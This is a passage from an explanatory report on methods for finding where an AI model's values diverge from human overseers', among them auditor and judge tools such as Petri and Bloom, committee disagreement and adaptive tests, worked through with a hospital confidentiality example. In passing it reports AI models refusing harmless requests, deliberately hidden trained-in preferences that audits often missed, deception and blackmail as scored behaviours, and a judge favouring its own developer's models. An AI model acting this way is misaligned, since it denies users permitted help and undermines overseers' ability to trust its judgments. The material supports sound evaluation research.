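2. In the ideation stage, the model invents scenarios likely to bring the behaviour out, each with a situation, a user, instructions for the target and an environment. One might involve a driver who hides epilepsy from an employer, and another a promise to a teenager.
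3. In the rollout stage, a model plays the user and makes up the results of any software tools the target calls. The conversation ends when the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
4. In the judgment stage, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and also rates qualities such as realism. Another model then reports on the suite as a whole.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. A diversity setting controls how much the scenarios differ. At a setting of 0.2, a suite of 50 contains ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each. When Gupta and colleagues repeated scenarios, scores varied most from run to run for those with middling averages, so the hospital should repeat such cases before drawing conclusions from them.

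To check the judge, the researchers hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 means both raters put the transcripts in the same order), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Opus and the human raters agreed most on very low and very high scores, where agreement matters most for a rate based on a threshold. The few large disagreements came from jargon-heavy transcripts or different readings of borderline behaviour.

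With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 0.9. Gupta and colleagues also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of these two Claude models, which probably favoured them. More important for the hospital, the human labels recorded whether a behaviour was present. Comparing the judge's scores with these labels shows that it can recognise flattery or sabotage roughly as a person would, but not whether it can predict what a particular group of people would approve of.

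The choice of models also affects which cases the suite contains. When the researchers had several models write questions about politics, Grok 4 produced more questions with a Democratic slant than the others, while GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones. Settings can also change how target systems rank. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves when acting as judges, then measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all rankings match. *W* was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples in the seed and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the testing model did. The least biased model stayed last in nearly every ranking, but the order of the others shifted.

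Because Bloom writes new scenarios, it is poorly suited to producing test cases that differ by exactly one word. Users can fix the exact prompts for single-question tests, but that is close to using a template.

### Auditor agents that talk to the target

A clinician may mention the promise of silence only in a third message, after the assistant has recommended telling the sister. The assistant might then change its recommendation or defend it. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool for exploring conversations like this. One model, the auditor, simulates everyone and everything the target system interacts with, and another, the judge, scores the transcript.

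The investigators begin with a seed instruction, which in Petri is a short brief in ordinary language. In the hospital example, it could tell the auditor to play a clinician who promised a patient confidentiality and now wants to warn the patient's sister, and to find out what would change the assistant's advice. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor then writes the target's standing instructions, sets up any simulated software tools and sends the first message. On each turn, it reads the reply, prepares the next message or tool result, and lets the target continue. The target sees only its side of the conversation.

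The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point. The target then has no record of what followed, but the auditor does. If the assistant advises against the letter, the auditor can return to the start, leave out the promise and ask again. If the assistant now recommends the letter, the auditor can restore the promise and make the cancer more urgent. This is controlled variation within a conversation, as long as the auditor changes only the feature it means to change. The auditor can also write the beginning of the target's reply, which is called prefilling, but Petri now leaves this off by default because many providers don't allow it. The hospital should leave it off too, because a verdict that the auditor started writing is not clearly the assistant's.

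The judge first quotes the important moments, then uses the quotations to write a summary and explain its scores. Anthropic found that this order greatly reduced the number of details the judge made up. safety-research's *Scorer* lists the original version's 36 scoring dimensions, each running from 1 to 10. They include deceiving the user, flattery, blackmail, helping with terrorism and refusing harmless requests, along with a few for faults in the audit itself. Some exist mainly to keep the others accurate. Judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned because something else in it stood out, even though the rubric explicitly told them not to, and a dimension such as "disappointing" let them record that separately.

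In the pilot, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds, using five models as both auditors and judges. Each auditor ran every seed on every target, producing 7,770 conversations, and all five judges scored each conversation, producing 38,850 sets of scores. Because the judges read the same transcripts, researchers can distinguish a lenient judge from a well-behaved target. Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute scores, since many seeds weren't designed to bring out the behaviour that a given dimension measures. Comparisons between models are more informative.

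Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wanted the tool to be independent of any AI developer so that others would see its results as neutral. Petri 3.0, released at the same time, separates the auditor from the target so that users can alter either one. An add-on called Dish uses this separation to run audits inside real coding software, with the product's own instructions and tool definitions (Meridian Labs, *Petri Dish*). A hospital could write its own connection and audit its assistant as clinicians use it.

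Petri 3.0 also incorporates Bloom. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Bloom's first two stages now write the seeds and a scoring guide for the behaviour, which investigators can edit before Petri's auditor and judge take over. Petri has grown to more than 170 seeds and 38 dimensions, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* estimates that a full run typically takes a few hours. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the company's own auditor agents, which have considerable computing power to change tasks and environments and adapt to what the model does. When the agents expose a gap in the existing tests, OpenAI's researchers validate the finding and build a fixed test from it.

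### Control, scale, realism and cost

| | Causal templates | Bloom | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | High: one sentence can change while the rest stays the same | Moderate: the behaviour stays fixed but the wording varies | Low overall, though rollback allows comparisons from a shared starting point |
| Scale | Eight cases per scenario, and easy to extend | Typically 50 to 100 conversations per suite | Over 170 seeds, with several branches possible in each conversation |
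| Realism | Low: short, schematic stories | Moderate: simulated users and tools | Potentially high: long conversations, if need be inside real software |
| Cost | One short answer per case, plus human checks on the scenarios | Several model calls per conversation | Up to 30 turns per seed, plus a strong model to read the result |

Overseers' time is still the hospital's largest expense. The panel could judge 400 short stories in about 67 hours, at ten minutes each. But Petri transcripts often run to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Reading one could take more than an hour, so realistic cases are expensive to check as well as to produce.

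Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how widespread it is. The hospital could add a template as a third step. For example, a Petri conversation might reveal the assistant's odd attitude to promises, a Bloom suite could show whether it extends beyond genetics, and a template could test whether the promise itself causes the behaviour.

### Faults in the auditor and the judge

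Early versions of Petri's auditor often asked leading questions. In tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, the auditor sometimes asked "Are there any authorities that should know?", so the test measured whether the model followed instructions. Some auditors badgered the target, and others gave up after one refusal. Anthropic reduced but did not eliminate these problems by rewriting the auditor's instructions. A hospital auditor that asked "Surely her sister deserves to know?" would test how easily the assistant gives way, and would show the overseers little about what the assistant would decide on its own. Naming the suspected behaviour in the seed can focus an audit, but Anthropic found that it can also lead the auditor to push for the behaviour in unrealistic ways.

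Anthropic also found in 2025 that models were weak at inventing scenarios from scratch but good at varying scenarios that a person had supplied. Models have improved a great deal since, and OpenAI's agents already change their own test environments. But a person still usually writes the original scenarios, and the variations tend to stay close to what that person had in mind.

Some auditors malfunction. In the pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook itself for the target in about 10% of conversations and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* therefore tells users to check the scores for the audit's own quality, such as whether the scenario was coherent and plausible, before trusting any score for the target.

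The length of the conversation can also affect the result. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare versions of GPT-4.1 trained on differently filtered data, with 1,500 audits for each version. In audits of up to 30 turns, the version trained on data filtered by a new method scored 0.09 points worse than the original model on a ten-point scale, and the version trained on unfiltered data scored 0.13 points worse. In audits of up to 10 turns, the order reversed, and the filtered version scored 0.31 points worse and the unfiltered version 0.26. These differences are small, but a team that ran only the short audits would have favoured the unfiltered data, which did worse in the long ones.

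Judges have their own biases. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, although it broadly agreed with them about other developers' models. Anthropic reports only slight evidence that judges favour models from their own family. o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10 and underrated worrying transcripts. Judges were also not fully consistent, as two sets of scores from the same judge on the same transcripts typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. For the hospital, a judge from the same developer as its assistant would carry much the same risk as a surrogate built from the assistant's own model.

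Judge models may also become more lenient when they score many things at once. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave judges a rule by itself and then within a larger set. The judges were almost always more lenient with the larger set, and the inconsistency grew with the number of rules. In one example, an assistant had told a parent to try giving a ten-year-old melatonin for a few weeks, without suggesting they see a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule on regulated advice, but none when it checked OpenAI's whole Model Spec. Training the judge and clarifying the rules helped, but telling it to reason in a structured way didn't do so reliably.

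Petri's judge scores dozens of dimensions in a single pass, according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*. Graded dimensions differ from rules, and Anthropic had the impression that extra dimensions sometimes improved the broad scores, so the leniency may not fully carry over. The hospital can easily avoid the question by judging disagreement with its overseers in a separate pass.

### Adding the overseers to the judging

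Suppose the genetic case comes up in a Petri audit. The assistant advises the clinician not to write to the sister, explains why, and suggests another conversation with the patient. It is honest, polite and careful, so the judge gives it low scores for misconduct and perhaps a high one for admirable behaviour. The panel thinks the advice is wrong, but none of the default dimensions reflects the panel's verdict, so the transcript looks uneventful. A judge might also make the opposite error and mark the assistant down for recommending a breach of confidentiality that the panel would approve.

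Petri can apply other standards when someone has written them down. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, then audits models against each document. The hospital has no document that sets out its overseers' values, so it can't simply swap in a better rubric.

Petri's default scenarios and scoring are designed to find harmful conduct, so a search for value disagreements needs different ones. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) trained small models to favour owls or the soft drink Fanta only when the subject came up, and replaced Petri's defaults with versions aimed at preferences in general. Even with these changes, an audit session identified the owl preference only 37% of the time and the Fanta preference 33% of the time. These preferences were deliberately hidden,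 and a disagreement about promises might be easier to find, but the result shows how often an auditor can miss a preference when it doesn't know the topic.

Other researchers have already added a second judge to Petri for a different purpose. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), the usual judge scored each transcript without any other information. A second judge then compared the transcript with the target's earlier descriptions of its own behaviour. The hospital could use a similar arrangement, with the overseers' verdicts in place of the self-descriptions:

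1. A model extracts the case from the transcript as a short description of the facts and the proposed action, leaving out the assistant's verdict and arguments. Each branch that changed the facts becomes a separate case.
2. Investigators put the description to the assistant in a fresh conversation, using their standard question, and record *M(x)*.
3. The surrogate overseer reads the same description and predicts how the panel would split, without seeing the assistant's answer.
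4. A formula, such as the one for excess disagreement, compares the two.
5. The panel judges the cases with the largest predicted disagreement, along with a random sample of the rest.

The second step also checks the first. If the assistant opposed the letter in the original conversation but supports it when it reads the description, either the description omits something important or the auditor talked the assistant into its earlier answer. The investigators need to find out which before they consult the panel.

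The hospital could instead add the panel's past verdicts to the instructions for Petri's judge, which users have been able to extend since version 3.0.3, and ask the judge for a single "disagreement" score. This would take fewer steps, but the judge would read the assistant's arguments before predicting what the panel thinks, so a persuasive assistant could shift the prediction towards its own view. Keeping the steps separate also lets the hospital improve its surrogate later and rescore the stored cases without repeating the conversations.

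## Steering the search towards disagreement

Once the hospital can predict how much its assistant and its panel will differ on a case, it can use the predictions to choose which cases to write next. If the predicted difference is large for a letter to a patient's sister, a letter to all four of the patient's siblings is probably a better next case than one picked at random. A steered search needs a score to maximise, which can be based on comparing the assistant with a surrogate overseer or on how much several AI systems disagree with one another.

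### Scoring each case by the gap

The direct form of steered search is a loop:

1. Investigators put each case to the assistant several times and record *s*, the share of its answers that are "permissible".
2. The surrogate predicts *p*, the share of the panel that would answer "permissible".
3. A formula turns the two shares into a score. The example below uses excess disagreement, (*s* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*).
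4. Investigators keep the highest-scoring cases and drop the rest.
5. A language model reads the survivors and their scores, then writes new versions that might score higher. The loop starts again with these.

The table shows two rounds with invented numbers. Investigators ask the assistant about each case ten times, keep the best two of the four cases and have the model write two versions of each.

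| Round | Case | Assistant | Surrogate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warn the intended victim of a violent patient | 100% | 95% | −4.5 points |
| 1 | Tell a wife about her husband's affair | 0% | 5% | −4.5 points |
| 1 | Report a bus driver who hides seizures | 90% | 95% | +4.5 points |
| 1 | Write to the sister about a hereditary cancer, despite a promise | 0% | 60% | +12 points |
| 2 | The bus driver has already stopped driving | 0% | 10% | −8 points |
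| 2 | The clinician promised the bus driver silence | 60% | 90% | +24 points |
| 2 | The clinician never promised the patient silence about the cancer | 90% | 75% | −7.5 points |
| 2 | Four siblings are at risk, and screening nearly always works | 0% | 80% | +48 points |

Adding a promise to the bus driver's case moved the assistant from 90% to 60%, and removing the promise from the genetic case moved it from 0% to 90%. Both of the leading cases now contain a promise, although nobody told the rewriting model to look at promises. The two rounds took 80 questions to the assistant, eight predictions from the surrogate and none of the panel's time.

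The panel then judges the case along with four siblings. If about 80% of the members approve of the letter, the hospital has a strong candidate disagreement. If the members split evenly, the excess disagreement is zero, and the search has found a mistake in the surrogate. The hospital can still use the panel's verdicts by adding them to the surrogate's training data before the next round.

Researchers can also train the question-writing model on the scores instead of showing them to it, as Perez and colleagues did with reinforcement learning. Either way, a search that keeps only its best cases tends to settle on one theme, as theirs did on the word "invisible". The hospital's search could easily spend its remaining rounds on promises. (An archive that stores good cases of many kinds helps to prevent this.)

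### Disagreement within a committee

A gap-scored search depends on the surrogate, which is least reliable on unfamiliar cases. Investigators can search without a surrogate by comparing several AI systems with each other and sending the panel the cases on which the systems disagree.

The idea comes from query by committee, a method that Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky devised in 1992 for choosing which examples a person should label for a learning system. Researchers train several models on the same labelled examples, so that all of them fit the data so far. They then look for an unlabelled example on which the models disagree and ask a person for the answer. Whatever the person says, some of the models must be wrong, so the answer helps to choose between them. In the ideal case, each answer rules out half of the remaining models, so ten answers reduce 1,024 models to one.

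In 2022, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues used the same reasoning in *Testing the Limits of Natural Language Models for Predicting Human Language Judgments* to find where models depart from people. They compared nine language models, ranging from simple counts of word pairs to GPT-2, on which of two eight-word sentences was more likely to occur. They asked 100 native English speakers the same question.

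The researchers began with 90 random pairs of sentences from Reddit. On average, any two models agreed on 84.5% of these pairs. In this test, the models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices. None of them, not even the table of word pairs, fell significantly short of the noise ceiling, which is the best score a model could reach given how much people differ among themselves.

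The researchers then searched for "controversial" pairs, on which two models gave opposite answers. They selected ten pairs of real sentences for each of the 36 possible pairings of models. Six of the nine models fell significantly below the noise ceiling on these pairs. They also made synthetic pairs by replacing words in a real sentence so that its probability dropped under one model but did not drop under another. Every model except GPT-2 fell below the ceiling on the synthetic pairs, and the three weakest did worse than guessing.

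Golan and colleagues had people judge the sentences only after the search had finished. They did not need human answers to guide the search, because when two models disagree, at least one must be wrong. Similarly, if the hospital's assistant calls a disclosure wrong and another model calls it permissible, every overseer who reaches a verdict will disagree with one of them, though the hospital still needs the panel to find out which.

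### Twelve models and 300,000 value conflicts

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, applied committee disagreement to values. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a choice between the two values. One request was about whether an internet company should charge low-income areas less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness.

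Neutral requests often let a model avoid taking a side, so the researchers also generated two biased variants of each, in which the user clearly favours one of the values. They used three models to write the scenarios because each tended towards its own style and topics. Removing refusals and incomplete attempts left more than 410,000 scenarios, and the main analysis used a varied subset of about 300,000.

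Twelve models from four developers answered each scenario. Asking a judge model directly for a number gave unreliable results, so Claude 4 Opus first described seven possible ways of answering, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). It then matched each answer to one of the seven descriptions, and did the same for the second value. The measure of disagreement is

*D*(*x*, *M*) = max(SD of the scores on value 1, SD of the scores on value 2),

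where *M* is here the set of models compared and SD is the standard deviation of their scores. If six models score 5 on a value and six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is the threshold that the researchers set for high disagreement. A standard deviation can never exceed half the range, so any scenario that reaches the threshold must include two models at least three points apart. More than 70,000 scenarios showed this kind of wide divergence.

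The researchers then checked whether disagreement pointed to a problem. For the five OpenAI models among the twelve, three judge models compared the answers with OpenAI's published specification. An answer failed if most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column of the table is based on 1,000 scenarios.

| | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
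|---|---|---|---|
| All five comply | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

When five models give very different answers, at least one of them ought to be acceptable. If all five fail, Zhang and colleagues therefore take this as a sign that the specification contradicts itself or is unclear. For instance, someone may ask for risky information that has legitimate research uses. Helping would break a safety rule, but refusing would break the instruction to assume good intentions.

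The judges agreed only moderately on what counts as a failure, with a Fleiss' kappa (the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36% each. The failure rate also depends heavily on how their verdicts are combined. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% if an objection from any one judge was enough.

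Filtering for disagreement clearly helps find failures. All five models failed in about 51 of every 1,000 scenarios on which they disagreed, compared with about 11 of every 1,000 random scenarios. But other models, not people, judged failure against a written specification, so the study cannot show that disagreement between models predicts disagreement with overseers. The researchers' summary, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, leaves human feedback to future work. It also lists other limitations: the values came from Claude's conversations, Claude models did most of the judging, and gaps in a specification are only one possible cause of divergence.

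Another reason for the hospital to be cautious is that these scenarios force a choice between two legitimate values, and clinicians might well be as divided over them as the models were. When clinicians are divided, excess disagreement is low whatever the assistant answers. A high *D* can therefore lead a search to questions that people disagree about, when the hospital most wants to find cases where its overseers agree with each other but not with the assistant.

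*D* is also poor at picking out a single dissenting system. If eleven models score 5 and the assistant scores 1, the standard deviation is only about 1.1. Even with a five-point gap, it stays below 1.5. To find such systems, Zhang and colleagues separately classed a model as an outlier if it differed by at least four points from at least nine of the other eleven. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were outliers most often. Grok answered requests that most other models refused, while Claude refused some that the others treated as harmless, such as a student's request for code to sort a list. An outlier measure is the better choice for a hospital with one assistant to check.

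### Rewriting questions to widen the disagreement

Zhang and colleagues generated their scenarios first and measured disagreement afterwards. Yao et al. (2026), in *AdAEM*, use measured disagreement to guide how they revise their questions. Their system starts from general topics and rewrites questions until different models express different values in their answers. According to *AdAEM*, existing tests are often so generic that they capture only the safety values models share. Almost any model will agree that fairness is good, but models may differ over whether a company should allow overwork for higher pay.

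AdAEM's objective has two terms. The main one is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far several probability distributions differ from one another. Let *pᵢ* describe how often model *i* expresses each value when answering a question, and let *H* be entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is. With equal weights for all the models, the divergence is

JS = *H*(average of the *pᵢ*) − average of the *H*(*pᵢ*).

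Suppose one model appeals to security in 90% of its answers to a question and another does so in 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the divergence is about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both models appealed to security half of the time, the average would still be 50%, but each model would have an entropy of 1 bit and the divergence would be zero. The divergence therefore increases when the models differ from each other, but not when they are equally undecided.

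The second term in AdAEM's score separates the model's values from the question's by favoring questions whose answers express values different from those in the question. A question such as "Isn't it cruel to hide a cancer risk from someone's sister?" already expresses concern for the sister, and a model may simply echo that concern.

Changing a question changes the answers, so AdAEM alternates between two steps. In the first, it keeps the question fixed and samples answers from each model. It selects answers that fit the question, clearly express that model's values, and differ from the other models' answers in both values and meaning. In the second, it keeps the selected answers fixed and rewrites the question so that it still fits them but is less likely to draw the same opinions and values from the other models. The two steps repeat until the score barely improves.

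The system also has to decide which topic to work on. It picks the topic with the highest value of

*Q* + √(2 ln *B* / *C*),

where *Q* is the average score of the topic's questions so far, *C* is the number of times the system has tried it, and *B* is the total number of attempts allowed. The second part is a bonus for neglected topics. With the 1,500 attempts that the researchers allowed, the bonus falls from about 3.8 after one attempt to 1.2 after ten. A topic with mediocre results therefore still gets another chance if the system has hardly explored it.

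Yao et al. began with 1,535 topics and ended with 12,310 questions, which refer to 106 countries. They saved money by using four cheaper models to guide the rewriting. Nine models, including those four, gave the final scores. Social scientists rated the questions 31.6% better at revealing differences in values than general questions written by people, and 6.7% more reasonable. They also instructed one model, o3-mini, to favour particular values. Its scores on those values rose by 31% and its scores on opposing values fell by 58%, so the test responds to a known change.

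They then used the questions to compare how 16 models prioritized ten basic values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition and benevolence. Models from the same family tended to have similar priorities, whatever their size. Priorities also depended on the topic. The Chinese model GLM gave security high priority in questions about philosophy and belief, but lower priority in questions about technology. An overseer who tested GLM on only one of these topics would get a misleading picture of its priorities.

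AdAEM has two drawbacks for the hospital. It concentrates on fewer topics as it uses more of its budget, and it records the values a model mentions regardless of whether the model answers yes or no. Two models could give opposite verdicts on the letter and both appeal to benevolence, one towards the sister and the other towards the patient, and AdAEM would count them as alike. It would also count two models as different if they approved of the letter for different reasons. That could warn the hospital of a disagreement that no verdict shows yet, but finding differences in verdicts would require replacing the values in the formula with "permissible" and "wrong".

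### Fitting the difficulty to the model

Some exams adapt to the candidate, giving a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. *Raising the Bar* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to testing a model's values, with a system called GETA. GETA searches for the point at which a model's answers begin to depart from human values, rather than for the largest disagreement.

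GETA relies on item response theory, a branch of statistics that education researchers use to design tests. Each model has a level of value conformity *a*, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *c*, which says how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The probability of an acceptable answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*c*(*a* − *b*))).

The information a question gives about *a* is *c*²*P*(1 − *P*). This is greatest when *b* equals *a*, which is when the model passes half the time. For example, suppose *a* is 1 and *c* is 2. A question with a difficulty of 1 gives one unit of information, while a question with a difficulty of −1, which the model would pass 98% of the time, gives only 0.07. About 14 of the easier questions would give as much information as one of the harder questions.

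Ordinary adaptive tests choose from a fixed bank of questions, which can leak into a model's training data or become too easy. GETA trains a small language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. In each of ten rounds, it writes 100 questions for each model under test, aimed at that model's current level. All the models answer them, and GETA estimates how difficult each question was. It then uses the ten questions closest to the requested difficulty to update the model's level, and trains the question-writer on those that missed by a wide margin.

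Jiang and colleagues designed GETA mainly to keep tests from going out of date. In their experiments, it assessed eight models from 2023 and early 2024 on social bias, ethics and toxicity, using about 150 adaptive questions. Its results matched public safety leaderboards and other sets of questions better than the results of older methods did. Overall validity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.88 for GETA and 0.76 for a standard adaptive test.

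Most of that gain came from how GETA estimates difficulty. When Jiang and colleagues kept its statistical model but replaced the question-writer with a fixed bank of questions, validity fell only to 0.86, and it rose slightly on unfamiliar kinds of question. When they kept the question-writer but used a simpler estimation method, validity fell to 0.49, so new questions were of little use without accurate estimates of their difficulty.

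The hospital could count an answer as a pass if it matches the surrogate's prediction. GETA would then be good at finding boundaries, such as how imminent a harm must be before the assistant accepts a breach of confidentiality. But it puts all cases on a single scale of difficulty. An assistant with an unusual attitude to promises might fail cases that every other system passes easily and pass the hard ones. A single level of conformity would average out this pattern, which is what the overseers want to know about.

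### Errors that the systems share

A committee of AI systems can reveal a disagreement with the overseers only if its members disagree with each other. If every system makes the same mistake, the case looks settled and the search skips it.

There is good evidence that models share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a second dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs, so the overlap may well have grown as models have improved.

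*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a more extreme figure, with models that missed a question choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. If the same is true of moral cases, the hospital should not use a committee's majority verdict in place of the panel's, but it could still learn something from a lone dissenter.

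Moral cases may be worse, though, because models can lean the same way on a whole class of them. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that the models usually preferred doing nothing to acting, and more strongly than a representative sample of 285 Americans did. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* adds that the bias persisted in more realistic situations. Writing to the patient's sister is an action, so a committee with this bias might unanimously oppose the letter, giving a disagreement score of zero, even if most of the panel supported it.

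In the study by Zhang and colleagues, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers count this as a breach of the specification, which requires models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. A search that followed only disagreement between the models would have skipped this scenario.

Building the committee from different developers' models helps, but the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that it helps less when all the models are good. The hospital can also add a surrogate trained on its own panel's verdicts, which brings in information that the other systems lack. Instructing committee members to judge from different moral outlooks will produce more disagreement, but it covers only the outlooks that somebody thought to include.

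The panel also has to judge a random sample of the cases on which every system agreed, as in the audit of the surrogate. A few hundred cases should be enough to reveal a common bias, such as a general preference for inaction, but usually not a rare one.

### Cases that fool the scorer

A search finds whatever raises its score, including errors in the score itself. Suppose the assistant and the panel agree exactly on 10,000 cases, but the surrogate's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The largest apparent distance between them would typically be about 40 points. Searching more cases makes this worse, because the largest error tends to grow with the number of cases.

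Rewriting adds to the problem by moving cases towards wherever the scorer is weakest. For example, Golan and colleagues' synthetic sentences separated the models better than real ones did, but many were nonsense. GPT-2 gave a much higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant", and all ten people who saw the pair chose the second. This was a real failure of GPT-2, which the study was testing. In the hospital's search, however, the overseers would learn nothing about the assistant's values from a garbled case about a patient who is both dead and refusing consent.

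Even clear wording can mislead. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral verdicts. Most of the models Cheung and colleagues tested tended to answer "no", so the verdict could depend on whether the question was about acting or refraining. A search that can vary the phrasing could therefore raise its score by finding wording that alters the assistant's verdict but changes nothing a clinician would care about.

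Judge models can be exploited in the same way. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) had several models rate the same texts from −10 to +10 for how strongly they supported or opposed a value. Some texts received strongly negative ratings from one model and strongly positive ones from another, and rewording the prompt changed the size of the ratings. The danger is greater when one model does several jobs. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) used GPT-4o both to write its questions and to score the replies of ten models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4o's scores correlated well (0.87) with the models' own ratings on a standard questionnaire. This is reassuring about the questionnaire but doesn't show that GPT-4o scores the longer replies to its own questions accurately.

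The hospital can reduce these problems in several ways, each of which has a cost:

- It can fix the form of the question and let the search change only the facts of the case. This rules out tricks with labels and phrasing, but facts can also be bizarre.
- It can score each case in several wordings and keep the smallest gap, so that a case survives only if every wording produces a disagreement. This multiplies the number of queries, and paraphrases written by one model may share the feature that caused the false result.
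- It can restrict the search to real or realistic cases. Golan and colleagues' real sentences were readable and still revealed failures in six models. But a search through existing cases cannot reach situations that nobody has recorded.
- It can ask a judge to rank cases instead of rating them. In the tests by *VALUEFLOW*, rankings varied less between models and wordings and agreed better with human labels. A ranking shows which of two gaps is larger, but both may be trivial.
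- It can guide the search with one surrogate and check the results with another that played no part in it. AdAEM's final scores only partly meet this standard, because four of the nine scoring models had also guided the rewriting. Even a separate surrogate may share the first one's errors, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest.

The most dependable protection is to have the panel judge the leading cases every few rounds, so that the hospital can retrain the surrogate on the ones it got wrong. The next search will then target the surrogate's remaining mistakes, much as Dinan and colleagues' crowdworkers found subtler ways past each retrained classifier. The hospital should therefore track how many of the leading cases the panel confirms in each round. If predicted gaps keep growing while the panel confirms fewer of them, the search is mostly finding faults in the surrogate, and further rounds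 will waste the panel's time until the hospital repairs it.

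## Covering novel and extreme cases

To find out what a steered search has missed, the hospital needs to describe the cases the search could have tried. *Coverage* is the share of a defined space of cases that a search has examined, so it depends on how the hospital defines the space. Suppose the hospital gives each of its eight factors four levels, which makes 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. A thousand cases could include every pair of levels from different factors but would cover only 1.5% of the full combinations. They could also leave out patients who have died, because nobody made death a factor.

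### Combinations of factors

Software testers have the same difficulty with programs that have many settings. One of their tools is the covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of levels of any *t* factors appears at least once. When *t* is 2, they call this pairwise coverage. Eight factors form 28 pairs, and two four-level factors can combine in 16 ways, so the hospital has 28 × 16 = 448 pairs of levels to cover. Each case covers 28 of them, which is why a few dozen cases are enough. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) gives 21 as the smallest possible number of cases for seven four-level factors, so eight factors need at least 21. The panel could judge thirty cases in five hours, and thirty well-chosen cases can cover every pair, while thirty random ones would miss about 65.

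NIST, the American standards agency, gives a smaller example with four factors that have two levels each. Five tests cover every combination of levels for any two of the factors. The table applies the same pattern to a simplified version of the hospital's problem.

| Case | Promise of silence | Harm | Patient | People at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Years away | Not asked | One |
| 2 | None | Tonight | Refuses | Several |
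| 3 | Given | Years away | Refuses | Several |
| 4 | Given | Tonight | Not asked | Several |
| 5 | Given | Tonight | Refuses | One |

The genetic case is not in the table, but case 3 differs from it only in the number of people at risk. An assistant that won't break a promise to prevent a distant harm will object in case 3, and if the panel approves of the disclosure, the hospital will find the disagreement. But suppose the assistant objects only when there is a promise, the harm is distant, and just one person is at risk. No row combines all three, so the assistant agrees with the panel on all five cases and the hospital doesn't find the disagreement.

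Pairwise coverage can also miss a disagreement that involves only two factors. The suite may contain a given pair in only one case, and another feature of that case may determine both sides' verdicts. If the only case with a promise and a distant harm is one where a warning would do no good, the assistant and the panel will both call disclosure wrong, for different reasons.

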